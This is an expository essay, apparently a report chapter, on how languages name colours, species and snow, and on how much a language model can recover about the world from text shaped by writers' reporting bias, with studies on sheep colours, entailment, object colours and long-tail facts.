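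Researchers can't always tell whether a pattern comes from need or from the body. Many languages have one word for both green and blue, which linguists call a "grue" term. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) debated with critics whether strong sunlight leads to such terms by discolouring the lens of the eye. The critics replied that the visual system compensates for such changes and that different communicative needs are a simpler explanation.

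### Names for plants and animals

Colours form a continuum, so any boundary between blue and green is somewhat arbitrary. Living things have clearer boundaries, since most of the animals in one place fall into distinct species. The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that people everywhere notice these natural groups and name the ones that stand out most, whether or not they are useful. Eugene Hunn, another anthropologist, replied in 1982 that people name only some of the species around them, and that usefulness strongly influences which.

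The best-known evidence for Berlin's side comes from bird names. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished there. Mayr and the villagers had similar eyes, which may account for some of the agreement. But members of a species also share ancestry and mostly breed with each other, whether or not anyone can see them.

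The evidence from plants is more mixed. In 1966, Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names in Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, with botanical species. Only about a third of the names matched exactly one species. Names that divided a species more finely tended to be for important crops, while names that covered several species tended to be for plants that mattered less. In 1974 the same researchers looked only at basic names, like "oak" rather than "white oak" in English. About 61% of the 471 basic names matched a single species, and most of the others covered several. The match between folk and scientific classification depends heavily on which names are compared.

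Both sides can find support in Tzeltal. Roughly a third of its basic plant names refer to plants with no known use, which is hard to explain if people name only what is useful. But Hunn pointed out that Tzeltal speakers, who eat some caterpillars and lose crops to others, distinguish many kinds of caterpillar but hardly distinguish among adult butterflies and moths. Adult butterflies are at least as easy to tell apart, so visible differences can't explain why the caterpillars have more names.

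Stringer (2024) uses examples from Indigenous classifications to argue that the universalist and relativist views of folk biology are compatible. The evidence from Tzeltal supports this if Berlin is mainly right about where the boundaries between named groups fall and Hunn is mainly right about which groups get a name and how finely people divide them.

### Snow, rain and other specialities

Linguists call it lexical elaboration when a language has unusually many words for a topic. The most famous example is the claim that Inuit languages have a great many words for snow. It goes back to the anthropologist Franz Boas, who did not claim a particularly large number, but later writers exaggerated it so much that the linguist Geoffrey Pullum called it a hoax. The count depends on what qualifies as a word, because speakers of Inuit languages can add many endings to one root to express in a single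 word what takes several in English.

In 2025, Temuulen Khishigsuren, Terry Regier, Ekaterina Vylomova and Charles Kemp tested such claims with 1,574 bilingual dictionaries. On the podcast Grammar Girl, Kemp described the basic measure as the proportion of a dictionary devoted to a concept such as snow. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Linguistic relativity*, the method confirmed 147 of 163 claims from earlier literature, or about 90%. Among 616 languages, Eastern Canadian Inuktitut scored highest for snow. Two other Inuit languages also scored high, and Japanese and Scots were in the top 20.

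These scores reflect more than the number of words for snow. The Inuktitut entries include "kikalukpok", which means noisy walking on hard snow, and an example sentence that mentions snow can also raise the score. A dictionary is also a human-written text, so its score may reflect its compiler's special interest in snow. The researchers advise checking surprising results against the original dictionaries. Their method covers only concepts that have a word in English, so it can't find a speciality that English speakers have never named. Still, it agrees with nine-tenths of the earlier claims, which suggests that it detects real differences between languages.

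In *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* (2016), Regier and colleagues found that languages with one word for both snow and ice tend to come from warmer places. They conclude that local needs can affect how languages divide up the world. Haspelmath (2025), in *tendencies of lexification*, connects this to a law Witold Mańczak proposed in the 1960s, that people draw finer distinctions among the things they mention often.

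A language can have many words for something its speakers need, even if it isn't especially common where they live. Some languages of southern Africa have many words about rain, although the region gets only moderate amounts. The University of Melbourne's *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?* suggests that people there talk about rain even when there is none, because they depend on it. Speakers of East Taa ask for rain using a respectful form of address for thunder, a term that could not be predicted from weather records alone.

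A culture's priorities can't be read directly from its dictionary. Majid, in *Comparing Lexicons*, accepts that many East African herders have large vocabularies for cattle, but warns that people can have few words for things that matter to them and many for things that don't. People can also express a thought that their language has no single word for. Marshallese has a word, "jatbo", for the smell of damp clothing. English speakers can describe the same smell in a few words, but they probably mention it less often because it takes more effort.

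Need also helps explain what vocabularies have in common. More languages have a word for "child" than for "parent". In *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues studied more than a thousand concepts and found that the concepts people talk about most are the most likely to have their own words across hundreds of languages. Having a word probably also makes a concept easier to mention, so each may influence the other. Still, the result makes it risky to treat agreement between unrelated languages as proof that their words follow the world, because people in every culture have some of the same things to talk about, such as children.

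### Words as inherited abstractions

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue that many people develop a language's vocabulary over many generations. Each learner receives thousands of abstractions that others have already worked out, even though the words may seem to reflect natural categories. Number words are their main example. Children learn them easily, though very few people could invent them. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count.

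They suggest that words change how people think as well as how they communicate. In experiments, people learn a category more easily when it has a name. People who have lost some of their language after a stroke can have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires attention to colour alone. The authors conclude that a powerful enough learner, human or artificial, can use language to recover much of the structure behind it. They describe this structure as the human umwelt, the world as it appears to creatures with human senses and concerns.

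The argument gives good reason to think that vocabularies are cultural products, but a cultural product can still describe something that doesn't depend on culture. A pile of seven stones has the same number of stones whether or not anyone has a word for seven, and a trader on another planet would find the same arithmetic useful. People's needs may explain why one society developed large numbers and another didn't, but they don't explain the order of the numbers.

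### Where need can move a boundary

Unlike colours, species have natural gaps between them, and a wide gap can keep the boundary between two words in place under very different needs. In the earlier example, three equally spaced shades shared two words, and a change in need was enough to move the boundary. If C is instead nine times as far from B as A is, the best boundary falls between B and C unless people need C less than about 0.3% of the time.

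Where the world has clear gaps, as it does between most kinds of local bird, the boundaries between words mostly follow them. On a continuum such as colour, perception narrows the choice of good boundaries, and people's needs then shift those boundaries. Needs have more influence over which things people name and how finely they divide them, for birds as much as for colours. For a word like "weed", there may be no gap in nature to follow.

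## What can a predictor of selective text recover about the world?

The text that language models learn from reflects people's choices about what to describe, which details to give and which words to use. A careful reader can still work out some of what they left out. If a newspaper reports every plane crash, a reader who finds no crash in a week of issues can infer that no plane crashed, although no article says so. The reader needs both the newspaper and a correct idea of how its editors choose stories. Similarly, what a language model can recover about the world depends partly on both its training text and how accurately it accounts for the way people chose what to write.

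### The most that text can supply

The route from the world to a text-trained model has two steps:

world → text → representation

People write text in response to the world, and training turns the text into a representation. Call the three X, T and R. The mutual information I(X; T) is the average number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the world. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

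I(X; R) ≤ I(X; T).

The proof takes a few lines. We can add up what the text and the representation together reveal about the world in either order, so

I(X; T) + I(X; R | T) = I(X; R) + I(X; T | R).

The bar means "given", so I(X; R | T) is the information about the world that the representation adds when the text is already known. It is zero because training used only the text. This leaves I(X; R) = I(X; T) − I(X; T | R). The last term is the text's information about the world that was lost in training, and it can't be negative.

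A larger model or a better training method can reduce that loss, but it can't supply information about the world that the text lacks. The information in the text includes everything that follows from it, stated or not. If one page mentions that all the sheep on a farm are black, and another that a ewe called Molly lives there, the corpus implies that Molly is black. The limit applies only to learning from text. Photographs, proof checkers and a designer who builds in knowledge of physics can give a model information that the text lacks.

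### Why common contexts count for more

Real models keep only part of what their corpus contains, and the way training measures error affects which part. Averaged over the corpus, the error −log q is

L = Σ p(c) [H(c) + D(c)],

summed over contexts c, where a context is the text before the token to be predicted.

- p(c) is how often the context occurs in the corpus.
- H(c) is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the model had the right probabilities.
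- D(c) is the extra error that comes from having the wrong ones. It equals Σ p(t | c) log [p(t | c) / q(t | c)], summed over possible next tokens t, and is zero when the model's probabilities q match the corpus.

Suppose one context makes up a thousandth of the corpus and another a millionth. Removing one bit of extra error from the common context lowers the average error a thousand times as much as removing one bit from the rare one. A model with unlimited capacity could get both right, so their frequencies wouldn't matter, but a model with limited capacity does better if it draws fine distinctions in the common context and coarser ones in the rare context.

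Some contexts also take more capacity to store than others. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analysed the last layer of a language model, which turns the representation of a context into probabilities for the next token. They found that a context with k equally likely continuations takes about k times as much capacity to store as a context with only one. Storing a rare context with many possible continuations is therefore a poor use of capacity, because it takes up more space and is seldom needed.

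Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare a limited model to someone filling a knapsack with the most valuable goods that fit. They consider unrelated facts that each come up with frequency p and together take H bits to store. If a model has M bits of capacity and learns nothing else, its lowest possible loss is

F(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0),

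where C is the loss that would remain after learning every fact. Each bit spent on the facts lowers the loss by p. When the same model also learns from ordinary web text, it should spend nothing on the facts until another bit spent on web text would lower the loss by less. The theory therefore predicts a threshold frequency, below which a model learns almost none of the facts.

To test this, the researchers invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into the filtered web corpus FineWeb-Edu. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when their biographies made up a quarter of the mixture or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the model's accuracy was still near zero after training on each one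 about 3,000 times.

Discarding some of the biographies worked better. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies, but accuracy rose to about 40% when the researchers discarded 44% of the set, so that each remaining biography took up more of the mixture. In another experiment, the threshold frequency fell as models grew, roughly as the theory predicts. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

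Models trained on ordinary text show a less abrupt version of this pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 of the models, model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. The number of works is an imperfect measure of how often each reference appears in training text, because a topic with more works also has more possible correct answers.

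How often a fact appears in the training text only partly determines whether a model recalls it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked individual facts during training and found that models recalled frequent facts better overall, but also learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that error falls early in training on common material and later on rarer material, so part of the gap in recall between frequent and rare facts may be due to timing.

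Most of these results concern isolated facts, such as where a particular person was born. A regularity can be much more useful because its benefits add up across many contexts. For example, knowing that unsupported things fall helps a model predict stories about glasses, ladders and apples, even if each kind of story is rare. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues similarly that models use their capacity for widely useful patterns first and use what remains for random facts. Limited capacity therefore favours general regularities and facts about things people write about a lot. The facts left out are mainly particular ones about things few people write about.

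### What colour are most sheep?

Even a model with unlimited capacity can't recover a fact that the text doesn't determine. For example, a flock might have 950 white sheep and 50 black ones. Writers rarely bother to call a sheep white, so they might mention the colour of only 2% of the white sheep but 60% of the black ones. They would then describe 19 sheep as white and 30 as black. About 61% of the colours mentioned would be black, although only 5% of the sheep are.

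Now imagine that half of the sheep are black and that writers find sheep of either colour fairly dull.

| | Mostly white flock | Evenly split flock |
|---|---|---|
| White sheep | 950 | 500 |
| Black sheep | 50 | 500 |
| Share of white sheep whose colour writers mention | 2% | 3.8% |
| Share of black sheep whose colour writers mention | 60% | 6% |
| Mentions of white | 19 | 19 |
| Mentions of black | 30 | 30 |
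| Sheep whose colour nobody mentions | 951 | 951 |

The counts are identical. The ratio of black to white in the text is the ratio among the sheep multiplied by the ratio of the two mention rates. This is 1/19 × 30 in the mostly white flock and 1 × 30/19 in the evenly split flock, or about 1.6 in both. A learner can get this product from the text but can't separate the two factors without more information. Any number of black sheep from 30 to 981 would fit the counts, given suitable mention rates.

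If these mentions were all that people wrote about sheep, both flocks would produce the same text, so the text would contain no information about which flock was real. The data-processing inequality implies that no training method could then distinguish the flocks.

Hal Daumé's blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016) reports that in real text "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean "white sheep" is more common by 1.5 to 1. The sheep that English and Korean writers see surely differ in color much less than that, so most of the difference must come from the writers. Many of the English examples refer to films, and others presumably come from the idiom for a disreputable relative.

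### Clues that settle the question

People also write things about sheep that they would be much less likely to write if half of all sheep were black. A commenter on Daumé's post found 64 Google results for "most sheep are white" and 2 for "most sheep are black". Neither of the two claimed that most sheep are black, since one called the idea untrue and the other was about "black face sheep". Sixty-four is a tiny number compared with all the mentions of black sheep, but such general statements are strong evidence because people would have little reason to make them about an evenly split population.

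Statistics help even more. A farm record that lists the colour of every sheep has the same mention rate for black and white sheep, so its proportions match the flock's. Suppose a record lists 95 white sheep and 5 black ones. If flocks were random samples of all sheep, this record would be about 3 × 10²¹ times as likely in the mostly white world as in the evenly split one. Real flocks are often a single breed, so a learner would need records from several farms, but still very few compared with the number of casual mentions.

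Contrasts are another clue. Someone who writes that one lamb was "unusually" black implies that most lambs are some other colour. The idiom "the black sheep of the family", which inflates the English count of "black sheep", is also a clue, because it makes sense only if black sheep stand out.

A learner could also correct the counts directly if it had a model of how writers choose what to mention. If it knew that they mention a black sheep's colour 30 times as readily as a white sheep's, it could divide the ratio of black to white sheep in the text by 30 to recover the true ratio. The correction depends on getting that number right. A learner that guessed 10 instead of 30 would conclude that 14% of sheep are black, when the true figure is 5%.

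A learner could estimate such a number by comparing casual mentions with statistics on subjects where the corpus contains both, such as car and plane crashes, and applying what it learns about writers' habits to sheep. But writers aren't consistent enough for a simple rule. Daumé notes that Korean text mentions white clouds more often than red ones, which matches the sky, but four-leaf clovers more often than three-leaf ones, which are far more common. A learner that assumed people leave the normal case unmentioned would be wrong about clouds.

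These clues are rare, so they contribute little to the training loss, and a small model might learn the misleading counts without them. But learning a general habit of writers, such as mentioning what is unusual, helps a model predict text on thousands of subjects and may well be worth the capacity. A model can also fit the biased counts and still learn the truth. A good predictor gives "black" a high probability in a sentence about a disgraced uncle and "white" a high one after "most sheep are". Even word2vec, a simple model, places "sheep" nearer to "white" than to "black" in a version trained on news, according to another comment on Daumé's post.

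### Recovering meaning from what people don't say

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) shows exactly how a model of writers can make text informative. The paper studies entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

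They began with very simple speakers, who choose at random from the sentences they believe to be true. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx).

Someone who has just said x believes it, so they might well say it again. If x entails y, they must believe y too, and are just as likely to say y next. If x doesn't entail y, some people who say x believe y is false and never say it, so p(xy) is smaller than p(xx).

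Real people rarely repeat themselves at random, so the researchers turned to speakers who follow a version of Grice's maxims, weighing what a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. The probability that such a speaker in situation w says y after x is proportional to

exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here I is the information that y adds for a listener who has heard x, c is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α sets how much information matters. With $ for the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

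p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, saying y after x tells the listener nothing new, and neither does repeating y, so only the effort of saying y affects each ratio. People almost never follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat". Omission hid the colour of the white sheep, but here it shows that the first sentence entails the second.

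The paper also proves a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice. An ideal predictor's probabilities determine a relation between meanings, such as entailment, if and only if any two interpretations of the language that disagree about the relation would give some text different probabilities. The two flocks of sheep fail the equivalent test because each text is equally likely with either flock, as long as people write only casual mentions. The theorem shows when recovery is possible but doesn't give a method for it.

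Recovery that is possible in principle may also require an impractical amount of text. The researchers estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. Language models can do better than counting because they generalise from similar sentences. But the test depends on how likely a sentence is to appear twice in a row, which happens so rarely that predicting it correctly barely lowers the training loss.

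In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven possible utterances, Merrill and colleagues could partly separate entailed pairs from the rest, and a simple language model did this better than raw counts. The researchers later found that the proof was flawed because a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it can also pass the test. A more important limitation here is that the theory's hidden "world" is what a speaker believes, so a predictor could learn what people's sentences mean without learning which of their beliefs are true.

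### The test on real text

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed pairs from others well above chance, and models that predicted text better tended to do so more clearly. The theory predicts that entailed sentences should be relatively unlikely to follow, but on the general collections the models gave them relatively high probabilities. The predicted direction worked better for sentences that differed in "and" and "or".

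The likely reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumed. In books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, the researchers found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences they examined were already implied by the five before them. They estimate that the figure would be at most about 0.005% if speakers always avoided redundancy. Many of the implied sentences repeated a point for emphasis. One reviewer, for example, complained about finding a lemon in a beer and then added that it was not an orange. Other implied sentences summed up a description or drew the conclusion of an argument.

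One proposed explanation for the reversal is that people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but this didn't fit the results. Another, that people habitually state conclusions, looks more promising, although it doesn't yet account for "and" and "or". Errors in the models' probabilities could also explain the reversal.

Real text therefore carries information about entailment, and models learn some of it. But without labelled examples to check against, anyone who had used Grice's maxims to infer entailment from the models' probabilities would usually have got the answer backwards. A wrong idea of how writers choose what to write reversed the conclusion here, whereas in the sheep example it only made a percentage wrong.

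### Separating what is there from what people mention

Margaret Mitchell, whom Daumé credits with the black sheep example, also worked on a method for correcting this kind of bias in image labels. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick, Mitchell and Girshick, 2015) points out that a program trained on human captions to label photographs learns to copy their omissions. People mention that a scooter is yellow but not that a banana is, so the program learns that bananas aren't yellow, or at least that it shouldn't call them yellow.

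Their solution was to divide the prediction in two. For each word, one part of the program estimates whether the thing is in the picture, and another estimates whether a person would mention it. Let z be 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the caption mentions it. For a picture I,

h(y | I) = Σ r(y | z, I) v(z | I),

summed over the two values of z. The presence part is v, the mention part is r, and h is the resulting prediction of what the caption will contain. Training compares only h with the captions, and nobody tells the program what is really in the pictures. Once it has learned both parts, it can report that a banana is yellow while predicting that no one will mention it.

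The equation alone has the same problem as the sheep counts, because a word that is rare in captions might name something rare or something too boring to mention. The researchers separated these cases partly by assumption. For the first half of training on one collection, the program treated everything present in a picture as mentioned in its caption, and it learned when people leave things out only after that. The pictures themselves also help. A banana and a scooter can be the same colour, and captions do call the scooter yellow, so the program can learn to detect yellow in both.

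On 73 kinds of object with known correct answers, the method raised average precision, a score out of 100, from 63.7 to 66.8. A version trained on the correct answers scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. On a set of Flickr photographs it nearly doubled the score, from 5.7 to 11.2, but that score measured agreement with people's own tags, so the result mainly shows that the method was better at predicting what people mention.

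In a comparison on 1,000 common caption words, almost all the improvement disappeared when the part of the program that modeled what people mention couldn't use the picture. A fence is more worth mentioning when it stands between a person and a bear than when it is at a football match. The program needed information about the situation to correct for people's choices about what to mention.

The program saw each picture directly, but a language model trained only on text has no such second source. The nearest equivalent might be several accounts of the same event by people with different interests, such as a farmer's inventory and a tourist's diary. Photographers are selective too, and Daumé points out that they like to photograph black sheep.

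### Can text separate meaning, fact and prejudice?

Recovering the right proportions wouldn't answer every objection. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that training on text also mixes up different kinds of truth. Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They are likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true at present and is harmless to use. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, since most nurses are women, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

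All three truths leave statistical traces in text. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society is organised. Resnik claims that a model trained only to predict text has no basis for telling these patterns apart.

This seems too strong as a claim about what text contains. People can write about a nurse who wears green without explanation, but they need to explain a nurse who doesn't work in healthcare. They write "male nurse" to mark an exception and have little reason to write "healthcare nurse". They also write articles complaining that patients mistake female doctors for nurses. The general theorem of 2022 implies that an ideal predictor can recover the distinctions from differences like these, provided that drawing the distinctions differently would change how likely some text is. Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof that models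 fail to encode them.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Resnik doesn't accept a model's answers to direct questions as evidence, because a model can describe a distinction correctly and still fail to apply it elsewhere. The 2024 entailment test avoids this problem by using the probabilities of ordinary sentences, and it shows that models learn some relations of meaning. But it doesn't cleanly separate meaning from fact. One sentence that the researchers counted as entailed concludes that the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* was probably an edaphosaur, which follows only if the reader already knows that it must belong to one of two groups.

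Resnik's objection is more convincing as a claim about what training rewards. After "the nurse said that", a model predicts better if it makes "she" more likely than "he", whatever the reason for the pattern. It might learn from other texts that people object to assuming a nurse is a woman, but next-token prediction rewards it for using that knowledge only where writers use it. Resnik cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English.

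Misra and colleagues gave their program separate parts for what is present and what people mention. Resnik suggests a similar design for language models, which would separate a word's lasting meaning from whatever else tends to appear near it. Pictures helped Misra's program make the separation for bananas and scooters. A model with only text would need another source of evidence, such as dictionary definitions, which are also written by people.

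## Do trained models repeat what writers leave out, or correct for it?

A language model could in principle work out that most sheep are white from text that mentions black sheep more often. Language models tested in 2020 and 2021 mostly repeated the distortions in their training text and sometimes exaggerated them. By 2022, the largest models avoided many of these mistakes. Models trained on captioned images have had more trouble correcting for such distortions, even when developers made them much bigger.

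### Breathing and dying

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) revisited the comparison between murder and breathing. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, such as blinking, eating and dying. They then gave sentences like "The person is ____" to three models of the time (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and compared each model's scores for the verbs with the estimated frequencies.

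They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(c) in the previous section, where zero means a perfect match. Plain counts from web text scored 2.94. RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the raw counts. The models gave better estimates than the counts for blinking and eating but worse ones for breathing and thinking, and they overrated dying even more than the counts did. BERT may have overrated dying so much because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web pages, overrated murders and arrests.

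A low score can be a good prediction about text, as with BERT and yellow bananas. These models repeated the bias when they continued a sentence, but they might have learned more about breathing than that task could reveal.

Shwartz and Choi also looked at what models predict will happen next. Given a prompt about a man turning on a faucet, GPT continued with "the water started running in a steady stream", but one continuation from GPT-2 described the man's blood spraying everywhere. Given a prompt about a man receiving a parking ticket, GPT-2 continued with his arrest. On a test with two possible causes or effects for each event, the best model scored 61%, compared with 55% for always picking the more common answer position.

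Gordon and Van Durme suggested that sentences like "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" could teach software what people normally expect. Shwartz and Choi tried to use this by having the models also score statements in which the expected thing surprisingly fails to happen. This usually made the results worse, because the word "not" had little effect on the scores. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. Onions and watering eyes often appear together, but running out of onions is no reason to expect watering eyes, and the model didn't detect this. The clue that Gordon and Van Durme described was in the text, but models of that generation couldn't make much use of it.

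### The colours of 521 objects

Colour makes a cleaner test because people can say what the right answer is. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They turned the ratings into a colour distribution for each object (a lemon is 73% yellow). They sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical colour (carrots), 208 with a few (apples) and 115 that could be almost any colour (shirts).

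In Google Books, a colour word came before 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, 9.7% of mentions of objects with a few colours and 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects. "Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues tested 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT. For all three kinds of object, the models' colour predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the counts in Google Books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements. The researchers concluded that training on text alone inherently limits how well a model can understand language.

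Another of their experiments makes that conclusion less certain. They trained a small program on 311 objects to predict an object's colours from a model's internal representation of the object's name, then tested it on new objects. The correlation with human judgements rose to about 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa, so these representations held more information about colour than the models' sentence completions had shown. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, reached 0.64.

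### Larger models, better colours

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They had each model complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color ____". In the main comparison, they first gave the model five completed examples about other objects.

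The table gives the percentage of objects for which each source's top colour was right. The last two columns give the correlation of the source's predictions with people's judgements and with counts in Google Books. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are third-party estimates. The figures for RoBERTa and GPT-2 are biased upward because Paik and colleagues used the best of several phrasings for each object.

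| Source | Parameters | All objects | Single-colour objects | Match with people | Match with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 37.6% | 42.9% | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 36.1% | 40.4% | – | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
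| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The largest models did best on the single-colour objects, whose colours people mention least. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the counts. Liu and colleagues also checked ten errors that the largest PaLM model made on single-colour objects. Only one, that picnic baskets are red, was a clear mistake. The others came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

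The largest PaLM model named the right colour for only 42.6% of all objects when given no examples, but for 63.9% when given one. One example about another object can't teach a model the colour of a banana, so it probably just made clear that the question was about typical colours. The model had already learned the colours, and it had also learned how people usually write.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two ways in which the model might have learned typical colours. The typical colour may come up in longer passages, where counts of neighbouring words miss it. Or models may learn how people use words like "most", which writers seldom combine with an unusual colour.

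### What more recent models know

Most evidence about current models comes from harder questions than what colour a carrot is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next. They then asked about the fact without the article, in different words and in both directions (where did Oasis play its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

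GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they got at least one question wrong for 25 to 33% of them. Reasoning first let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Well-known facts were only a few percentage points more likely to be stored than obscure ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

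These models have therefore learned nearly everything in the test, but how often people write about a fact still affects how easily the models recall it. The test can't measure what happens when writers leave a fact out entirely, because every fact in it was already on Wikipedia.

Knowing what is typical can also cause the opposite kind of error. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures that defy common sense. Most of the models identified an object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time, apparently because they relied on the colour such objects usually have. The models include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are no longer the newest. Models like these seem to overcorrect by missing the unusual detail that a writer would have mentioned first.

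### Which people's attributes get a mention

People also leave out what they consider normal when they describe other people. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, give the example of two photo captions, one about "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl". The first girl was white, and the annotator presumably saw no need to say so.

In a collection of 20 billion words of online news, "Black" accompanied about 1.3% of uses of "man" and "white" accompanied 0.53%, although the United States has several times as many white people as Black people. "Asian" accompanied "woman" nearly three times as often as it accompanied "man". Across racial groups and genders, larger groups tended to get more mentions, but not nearly in proportion to their size.

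The MARB dataset tests whether models reproduce these habits. It contains 28,500 English sentences from the web that mention "a person", "a woman" or "a man". Researchers can add a word about race, sexuality, gender identity or disability to each sentence and measure how much less predictable the sentence becomes to a model. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez tested three older models on race and three from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) on sexuality and gender identity.

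Every added word made the sentences less predictable, as expected, since most descriptions of people don't include such words. Predictability usually fell less in sentences about women. In all three older models, every racial term was more predictable before "woman" than before "man", and the difference was largest for "Asian". Adding a word also affects the measure by making the sentence longer, but this effect should be about equal for sentences about men and women.

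Making a model more accurate about the population wouldn't necessarily remove this pattern. A model might give the exact numbers of Asian men and women in the United States and still mention a woman's race more readily than a man's when it writes a story, because people do so in the text it learned to predict.

### Accuracy rises with frequency

Many facts are written down, but only by a few people. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy varies with the number of training documents that mention a fact. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around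 10,000 did.

The researchers tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents seem to have caused the better answers.

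Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar relationship in 34 models that connect images and text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in both the picture and the caption in five training collections. Performance followed the pattern

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f,

where f is the number of matching examples and a and b depend on the model and the task. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The pattern survived when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained on synthetic images and captions.

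They then collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, although the gap was smaller for the more capable models.

Smith and colleagues combined the effects of frequency and size in their study of scholarly references. Their formula for the quality of a model's references, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

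quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

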